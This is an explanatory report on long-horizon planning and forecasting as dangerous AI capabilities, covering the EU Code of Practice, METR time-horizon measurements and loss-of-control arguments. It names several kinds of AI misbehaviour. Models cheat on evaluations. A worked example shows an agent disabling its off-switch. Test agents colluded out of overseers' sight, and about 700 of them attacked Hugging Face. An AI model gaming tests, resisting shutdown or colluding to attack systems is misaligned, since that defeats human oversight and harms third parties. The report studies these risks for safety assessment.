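# Dangerous Planning and Forecasting Capabilities in AI Models, and the Role of Human Oversight in Assessing Them

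## What a dangerous capability is

In AI governance, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute materially to severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Since 2023, researchers and then regulators have listed such capabilities so that developers know what to test for before they release a model. Unlike most entries on these lists, long-horizon planning (choosing a sequence of dependent actions by their expected effect on a distant goal) and forecasting (stating what will happen, or how likely it is) need to be justified, because ordinary software has done both for decades.

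The most important official list for this report comes from the EU, whose AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These are models that learn from broad data and can do many distinct tasks. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties, though companies may choose another (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the potential sources of systemic risk, which is roughly the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A retailer's stock software also plans and forecasts, but nobody considers it a threat to public safety.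 This suggests that the entry is somewhat too broad and that the danger depends partly on factors it doesn't name.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and thirteen affordances and other sources of risk. Planning and forecasting share one entry in the list of capabilities.

A capability is what a model can do when someone, or the model itself, tries to get the result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition includes abilities that a model has but doesn't use. A model that knows about nerve agents but refuses to explain them and a model that knows no chemistry both give a poisoner no help, but only the first has the capability, which a different prompt or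 further training might bring out. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

That model lacks the propensity. A propensity is what a model tends to do when left to choose, and the Code's examples include discriminatory bias, "hallucination", power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks, which is a planning problem, but has a bias about gender or age. It could produce the best possible roster if those factors were absent, but its rosters are unfair or inefficient, which a test of its planning skill alone would not explain.

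Their mathematics makes the difference precise. The standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

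$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits between which it does no damage, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, so a model can fail by having too little or too much of the tendency. One example in the paper offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless tries for the $500. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second formula reduces to the first.

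In tests on six families of language models, a propensity estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tests covered four mild propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to make claims about things the model does not know. The results are therefore decent evidence that capability and propensity are separate and measurable, but much weaker evidence that anyone can yet measure power-seeking.

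*PropensityBench* (2025) gets closer to dangerous behaviour. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard of general language ability, and its safety score. The models are now at least a year old and leaderboard rank is a crude measure of capability, but the figure does not support the hope that more capable models will be safer. Testing still focuses more on capability than on propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares its model with rival models and human experts on capability tests, but includes only one propensity test, for lapses of honesty, which it describes as an initial step.

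An affordance is something a model's setting lets it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the examples of accessing the internet, running code and prompting other AI systems. It treats a capability as an upper limit, and affordances help determine how close the model can get to that limit. The Code's third list includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems. It also covers the wider context, such as the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the environment the model could affect.

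Researchers do not all use these words in the same way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has. An agent that lost access to a code interpreter would lose a capability in that sense, but in the Code's sense it would lose an affordance and could still program as well as before. Anyone comparing two risk assessments has to check which sense each one uses.

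### Where human oversight stands in the lists

Human oversight appears twice in Appendix 1.3. The list of capabilities includes "capabilities to evade human oversight", along with planning and forecasting. The separate list of affordances and other sources includes "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".

Under this scheme, requiring human approval does not make a model any worse at planning. If a model can plan a year-long campaign against a hospital network, it can still do so when an employee has to approve each step. The employee limits what the model can carry out, which may greatly reduce the risk. But an assessor who lowered the capability rating for that reason would be mistaking a feature of the setting for a feature of the model. The error would show if a customer removed the approval step, which requires no retraining.

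Under the scheme, a low level of human oversight is itself a potential source of risk. The recitals of the *Safety & Security Chapter* also call on providers to consider the software around the model and the computing resources it will have when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The two entries also interact, because a model that is good at evading oversight is under less oversight in practice than on paper. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises a version of this worry, that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances. Strategising, the third item in the Code's planning entry, means planning that takes account of how other people or agents, including overseers, will respond.

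### A source of risk is not yet a risk

The Code has a separate list of four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

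Planning and forecasting are not among these risks. The description of loss of control names factors from which it may emerge, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but planning is not one of them. The provider therefore has to work out how these capabilities connect to a risk. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios in which the risk could come about, runs evaluations, models the pathway to harm, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. Skill at planning matters to this assessment if it makes a step in a scenario easier or more likely. If no plausible scenario needs it, its entry in Appendix 1.3 has no further effect.

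The four risks are a minimum, and providers must search for others. The Code lists topics to consider in that search, including major accidents, economic security and the concentration of power. Exceptional political forecasting would fit more naturally under the concentration of power than under any of the four risks. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. The risks from stock software don't qualify because they aren't specific to high-impact capabilities.

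Earlier drafts were worded less carefully. The first came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a think-tank briefing. It used the terms "dangerous model capabilities" and "dangerous model propensities", as a law firm's summary, RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, shows. ACM Europe TPC, a technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, objected that planning, forecasting and strategising was "quite a generic term" that covered routine industrial uses. The final text keeps that term almost unchanged and drops "dangerous" from the heading.

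That was an improvement, but it addresses only half of the objection. The final list also includes image and audio processing and tool use, which are standard features of commercial models. An assessor should consider any capability on such a list, but its inclusion does not show that it is dangerous.

### The lists of 2023, and capabilities that enable others

The Code's entry clearly draws on earlier work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities and concerns harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of the nine is long-horizon planning, which means making plans with many interdependent steps, in many domains, adapting them when obstacles or adversaries appear, and applying this skill in novel settings without much trial and error. Forecasting is not listed separately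 but appears under "political strategy", where a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs is an example of the skill that helps someone gain and use political influence. The Code's phrase seems to merge the two entries while omitting the detail that made each of them narrow.

Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend). This deliberately pessimistic assumption lets developers assess what a model could do before anyone has settled what it would do, which they expected to be harder to determine. They excluded harm from a model doing an important job incompetently. The concern about dangerous capabilities is with effective plans and accurate forecasts. A faulty demand forecast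 that causes a city blackout is serious, but it is a problem of reliability, which the Code classes as a propensity.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) based a legal proposal on this idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (a near-synonym for general-purpose models) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their four examples were weapons design by non-experts, persuasive tailored disinformation, unprecedented cyber-offence, and evading human control through deception. They did not include planning or forecasting. They also proposed that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could attain without it, a condition that later lists tend to omit.

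Some capabilities on these lists are harmful almost by subject alone, and others matter mainly because they make the first group more effective. The Code's fourteen entries can be roughly divided this way, though the Code itself does not do so.

| Kind of capability | Entries in the Code |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful largely by subject | offensive cyber skills; weapons skills; manipulation, persuasion and deception; serious infringement of fundamental rights |
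| Enabling, by weakening human control | reasoning about itself; evading oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research |
| Enabling, by general usefulness | autonomous operation; learning new tasks; planning, forecasting and strategising; handling several modalities; tool use; control of physical systems |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Cyber skills also protect networks, and several companies openly aim to automate AI research. Still, the sorting helps explain why planning and forecasting look odd beside nerve agents. They carry no harmful content themselves, and they contribute to harm as parts of other capabilities on the list. In the list by Shevlane and colleagues, cyber-offence includes making effective decisions after a break-in while keeping to an objective, which is planning. Deception includes accurately predicting how a lie will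 affect a person, which is forecasting. Anderljung and colleagues' example of a model posing severe risk is an assistant that can design novel pathogens and also autonomously order their manufacture, a step that a human would have to take if the model could only design them.

Shevlane and colleagues note that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. A model that has weapons knowledge but plans poorly is therefore dangerous when a competent planner uses it. By the same reasoning, a model's planning ability adds little for an organisation that already has good planners, but much more for a lone attacker or a model acting without help.

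It is harder to decide which enabling capabilities to leave off the list. Shevlane and colleagues left out "generically useful capabilities" such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they acknowledged that these could also be relevant to harm. They included planning but gave no rule for distinguishing it from the capabilities they left out. The Code later included tool use. A list of every enabling capability describes a competent general-purpose model, so it does little to help a developer decide which result should cause alarm.

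### How a capability becomes a test result

Developers try to address this by testing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, ranging from a set of exam questions to a trial comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability in such a test, with prompts, tools or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code therefore requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers.

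A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer must take extra precautions. The Code calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Providers must define these tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities and other measures. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A safeguard is a measure added to reduce harm, such as refusals, monitoring or human approval.

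These tiers apply to the risks a provider has identified, not to the sources of those risks. A company therefore needs a tier for cyber-offence but not for planning. Planning still matters as a component of cyber-offence. If the tier is, say, "completes an intrusion of many stages without human help", assessors have to know how many dependent steps the model can complete before it goes wrong.

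## Long-horizon planning and how it is measured

Planning has four parts: a model of how actions change the world, a goal, some candidate sequences of actions, and a rule for choosing among them. A courier firm's routing software has all four. Its model is a map with an expected driving time for each road, and its goal is an empty van by six o'clock. The candidates are the possible orders of stops, and the rule picks the order with the best chance of finishing on time. In symbols, a planner that starts in state $s_0$ picks

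$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_n^*) = \arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \mathbb{E}_M\left[G(s_n)\mid s_0,a_1,\dots,a_n\right],$$

where $M$ is the model, $s_n$ is the state after $n$ actions, and $G$ scores how well that state meets the goal. Without the choice among sequences, only the model's expectation about $s_n$ remains, and that is a forecast.

Long plans are hard partly because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. Ten options at each of twenty steps make $10^{20}$ sequences, so practical planners drop poor branches early, set intermediate goals, or plan a few steps at a time and replan based on the results. Errors in the planner's model of the world also accumulate. If route-planning software has the wrong driving time for the first road, every later arrival time is wrong too.

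A language model can write out a plan in words, or act one step at a time in a way that happens to suit a distant goal, without containing anything like this search. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts a system as a planner if it plans in the full sense or comes close enough that the difference would not change anyone's predictions of its behaviour. This standard seems right for a risk assessment, since the harm from a plan doesn't depend on how the system arrived at it. But it requires assessors to infer planning from results, and nearly all the tests below score results.

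### Three meanings of "long horizon"

"Long horizon" can mean that a task's goal is far off, that many dependent steps lead to it, or that the work would take a skilled person a long time. These often go together, but a task can be long in any one of these senses and short in the other two.

| System | Time until the goal | Dependent steps | Skilled person's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pension calculator that picks a monthly contribution | 40 years | 1 | minutes |
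| A chess program in a three-minute game | minutes | dozens | minutes |
| A language model that writes a large program in one go | minutes | 1 | a working day |

A system can look far ahead without being dangerous, as a pension calculator does. Writing a large program can also involve planning far ahead when it is done in one shot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the non-profit testing group posts its measurements, reports that AI agents often write code this way, where a person would work by trial and correction.

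The EU Code's entry on long-horizon planning could mean any of the three. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) were clearer, specifying many interdependent steps. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also focuses on steps, specifically those an agent takes without a person. METR's time horizon, the best-known measurement in this area, is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works alone for eight hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

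### Planning agents, strategic awareness and strategising

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a "long-term planning agent" as one designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward are one kind. The definition sets no minimum length for the time horizon, so a stock system that orders toys in June for Christmas arguably fits it. The paper proposes a ban on building such agents, but only if they are "sufficiently capable", which excludes the stock system.

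*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The definition does not specify how far ahead a system must plan. Carlsmith adds a separate condition, strategic awareness, which requires the system's models to represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict about as accurately as a person what would follow if it tried to keep its operators from switching it off, and it would use such predictions in its plans. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

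The stock system fails Carlsmith's test however far ahead it orders, because its world model contains toys, suppliers and delivery dates but nothing about who can switch it off. An agent that plans only an hour ahead could pass. The content of a system's world model seems a better guide to whether the system is dangerous than the length of its plans, but it is much harder to measure, because developers can time a task but have no comparable scale for how well a system represents power.

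Strategising adds other agents' responses to the planner's model. Suppose a shop earns $1,000 a day. If it cuts its prices and its rival does nothing, it will earn $1,300, but if the rival matches the cut, it will earn $800. A planner that assumes the rival won't react will cut prices. A strategising planner first estimates the probability $q$ that the rival will match. Cutting prices then yields $1300(1-q) + 800q$ on average, which beats $1,000 only if $q$ is below 0.6. The shop can do this without any strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. Conversely, a system could understand very well what it would gain from more computing power and still be poor at predicting how a particular engineer will react when it asks for more.

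### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model plus a "scaffold", the software that supplies the model's tools and feeds the results back to it. Each agent now attempts each task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the data, reports around eight attempts per task for earlier measurements.

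The last step is to fit a curve for each model, which predicts the chance of success from the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $P$ is one half when $t = h$. The slope $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm makes each doubling of the task's length an equal step on the curve.

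Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, makes a good worked example. On METR's older set of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41.$$

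For an eight-hour task, $\log_2(289/480)$ is about $-0.73$, and the formula gives a success rate of about 43%. With a slope of 0.41, the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. Because this slope is gentle, the model should complete about two in five eight-hour tasks, yet it fails one in five 27-minute tasks. If the curve holds for short tasks, the model would reach a 95% success rate only on tasks under two minutes long.

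Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure doesn't show reliability because it uses a 50% success bar, and he would like to see results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. That's a fair reason for not publishing the number, but it doesn't make the 50% figure any more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent run its payroll unsupervised. For misuse, the 50% figure matters more than Marcus allows, because an attacker who can try again after a failure may find that success rate good enough.

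The human times are also less reliable than the curve suggests. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have for each task. Leaving out failed attempts shortens them, because the average then excludes people who would have needed far longer. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

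### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the task, it finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it completes them 90% of the time. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

An agent can also get that improvement by correcting its mistakes rather than making fewer. If it errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it also reaches 90%. This fits METR's observation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the full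 paper on the method, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Compounding can't be the full explanation, though. If each minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times Opus 4.5's actual 80% horizon. It would also succeed on 32% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 43% on METR's curve.

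METR's data on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, suggest that success on tasks of a given length depends mostly on which task it is and much less on bad luck during a run. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, all six would agree on about 3% of tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds observed.

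A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed at a particular two-hour intrusion every time or never, rather than half the time. A developer assessing that threat can only find out by testing the model on something very similar.

### The latest values

The usual source for recent models is *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January update that enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The first four rows below come from that update. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last two rows come from METR's announcements of May and June 2026.

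| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval or caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |
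| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | depends on how METR scores cheating |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the January figures are not quite comparable with the later ones. The effect of the correction is small compared with the width of the intervals around the estimates. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Data on how long people take is also sparsest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

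For GPT-5.6 Sol, the trouble comes instead from cheating, which in these tests means getting a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR checks for cheating with automatic searches and human reviewers, but someone still has to decide how to count a run in which a reviewer has caught the model cheating. For Sol, that decision changes the estimate more than twentyfold, a far bigger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Cheating is evidence about a model's propensities, but it makes the model's capability harder to measure.

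The growth rate is firmer, though it depends on the period and the tasks. METR's January update estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the older set of tasks, the estimate since 2023 was 165 days. When the tasks changed, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though the models were the same.

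Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. He found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that outside this range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also casts doubt on any 80% horizon within that range, such as the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, because if 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard, a tiny change in a model's success rate could move its horizon from one length to the other.

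METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one new task, a model has to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two verdicts are a little hard to reconcile, unless the bar is competent work rather than work METR would use.

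### Benchmark tasks and real work

Two AI companies have published success rates on their own staff's research tasks, which are messier than METR's. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

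If each of these percentages is placed at the middle of its band on a doubling scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because it fits a curve to two points and extrapolates far below both. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

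Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar result with a more careful method. It estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. By Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours, which is 15 to 27 times as long. Naam also reports gaps of 33 and 41 times, but those compare the companies' data with an extrapolation from a general capability index rather than with a measured horizon.

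Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the measure. A company's researchers know their own systems, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's work might then correspond to two hours or more on METR's scale. That would account for most of the difference at OpenAI but leave a sizeable one at Google. The comparison also mixes models from different companies, so neither ratio deserves much weight.

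The kind of work affected success at least as much as its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Earlier results from GPT-5 had suggested the same, since it either consistently succeeded or consistently failed on most of METR's tasks.

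### Whether a time horizon measures planning

One could object that METR measures persistence and error correction in software work rather than planning, and that a model could score well without pursuing a distant goal.

The objection is strong. Even a person can finish METR's tasks within hours or days. The model receives its goal at the start and can usually check its progress by running the code. An agent can get a long way by taking a reasonable step, reading the error message and fixing what went wrong, without ever thinking more than a step or two ahead. Witkin quotes the METR researchers' own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few make the agent economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Because no task involves other agents, an assessor can learn nothing about strategising from a time horizon. When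 resources are plentiful and mistakes aren't penalised, the agent also has much less reason to plan, because it can undo any step and so loses little by trying things out.

METR's time horizon gives some indication of how many dependent steps an agent can manage, because METR has rules for what counts as one task. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do it in parallel. The steps of a long task have to depend on one another. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent without any plan would keep repeating the same steps. However, the time horizon gives very little indication of how well an agent can pursue distant goals.

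Marcus also questions whether METR's horizon measures the model alone. He thinks that much of the recent progress comes from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. Tools are an affordance, so part of a rise in the horizon might come from the setting and not from the model. In a related test in January, METR ran five models on its older tasks with two different sets of testing software. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with one and 270 with the other, and for all five models the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Replacing one set of tools with a similar one evidently matters little, but the comparison doesn't show how the models would do with far fewer tools.

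METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software development, to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less robust data. Horizons there grew at a similar exponential pace, which makes the restriction to software less of a limitation. But they grew from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a figure from one field can't simply be applied to another.

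The usefulness of a time horizon for risk assessment depends on the scenario. It is decent evidence about whether a model could break into a computer network, because the work is software, an attempt at each step quickly succeeds or fails, and the attacker needs many dependent steps. In a two-year campaign to influence a government, feedback is slow, opponents respond and some mistakes are permanent, so a time horizon is poor evidence about whether a model could run one.

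Simulated businesses come closer to that second kind of problem. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine over a long period of simulated time. The model had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, all of which are easy individually. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In others, it went into what the paper calls "meltdown" loops, from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up. The models are long out of date, so their scores are little guide to how current ones would perform. But the experiment shows that an agent can be competent at every step and still fail to act coherently over months, which a set of short tests would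 miss.

Even this isn't a clean test of planning toward a distant goal. A shopkeeper who reorders crisps whenever the shelf looks empty may do well without thinking about next month. To separate foresight from routine upkeep, the simulation would need choices that cost money now and pay off much later, or rivals who react to price changes.

METR has also tested AI agents working within a budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which an AI agent and human researchers would get the same improvement for the same money. Below it, the agent is cheaper. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, mostly spent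 on ideas that failed, and cost roughly $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

An agent on the speedrun has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive experiment and when to give up on an idea. METR's older tasks seldom require such choices. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) included a low-budget version of the speedrun among five difficult tasks, alongside a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. The human side of the comparison is still unreliable, because METR estimated the cost from interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each record.

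## Why long-horizon planning could make a model dangerous

A model that plans well over many steps could help cause a disaster in two ways. A person could use it to plan something harmful, or the model could pursue a goal its operators did not intend. Only the second requires the model itself to have a harmful propensity, and most of the disagreement is about whether very capable planners would tend to have one.

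### Planning on behalf of an attacker

A small group that wants to cut off a city's water supply may well include someone who can break into a computer, but it probably has nobody who can manage a long operation by choosing what to do first, noticing when a step has failed and revising the later steps. People with that skill are scarce, and everyone the group recruits is another person who might go to the police. A model that planned well would remove both obstacles.

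Few people dispute that a model capable of long-horizon planning could, in principle, help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that malicious and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber-attacks, according to AI companies' own security analyses. This is evidence that models help attackers, but not that they help with planning in particular. Requiring the user to approve each step does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the user is the attacker.

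A person could also tell a model to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people might do this out of malice, and others because they have grown attached to an AI system and think its restrictions are wrong. Nobody knows how common these motives are.

### The argument that a capable planner would resist control

Cohen and colleagues argue that a model could become dangerous without anyone wanting it to. They start with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If such a system plans far more effectively than people do, and people might at some point withhold its reward, it has a strong incentive to take them out of the loop. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. Spelled out, it runs:

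1. The system picks plans by how well it expects them to serve a distant goal.
2. Resources and freedom from interference help with most such goals.
3. A capable planner can foresee that people might interfere, for instance by switching it off.
4. It therefore has reason to prevent this if it gets the chance.
5. A test cannot show that it would not, because a planner that recognises the test may behave well in it.

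They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable systems of this kind.

The argument doesn't depend on malice or on a wish to survive. Suppose an agent scores one point for every day it runs, and each day there is a 1% chance that its operators switch it off for good. It could disable the switch, which always works but costs it five days' points. If it looks $T$ days ahead and leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

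$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.99^t = 99\,(1-0.99^T),$$

and if it disables the switch, its score is $T-5$. An agent that looks 10 days ahead expects about 9.5 points if it leaves the switch alone and 5 if it doesn't, so it leaves it alone. An agent that looks a year ahead expects about 96 points or 360, so it disables the switch. The two options are about equal at 33 days. The two agents differ only in how far ahead they count.

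This suggests shortening the horizon. Cohen described a design for this, "boxed myopic AI", on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only its reward during that session. When the person presses a button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent might be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there can change its reward. Cohen admits that cutting the system off from the economy in this way would make it inconvenient for some uses.

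### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

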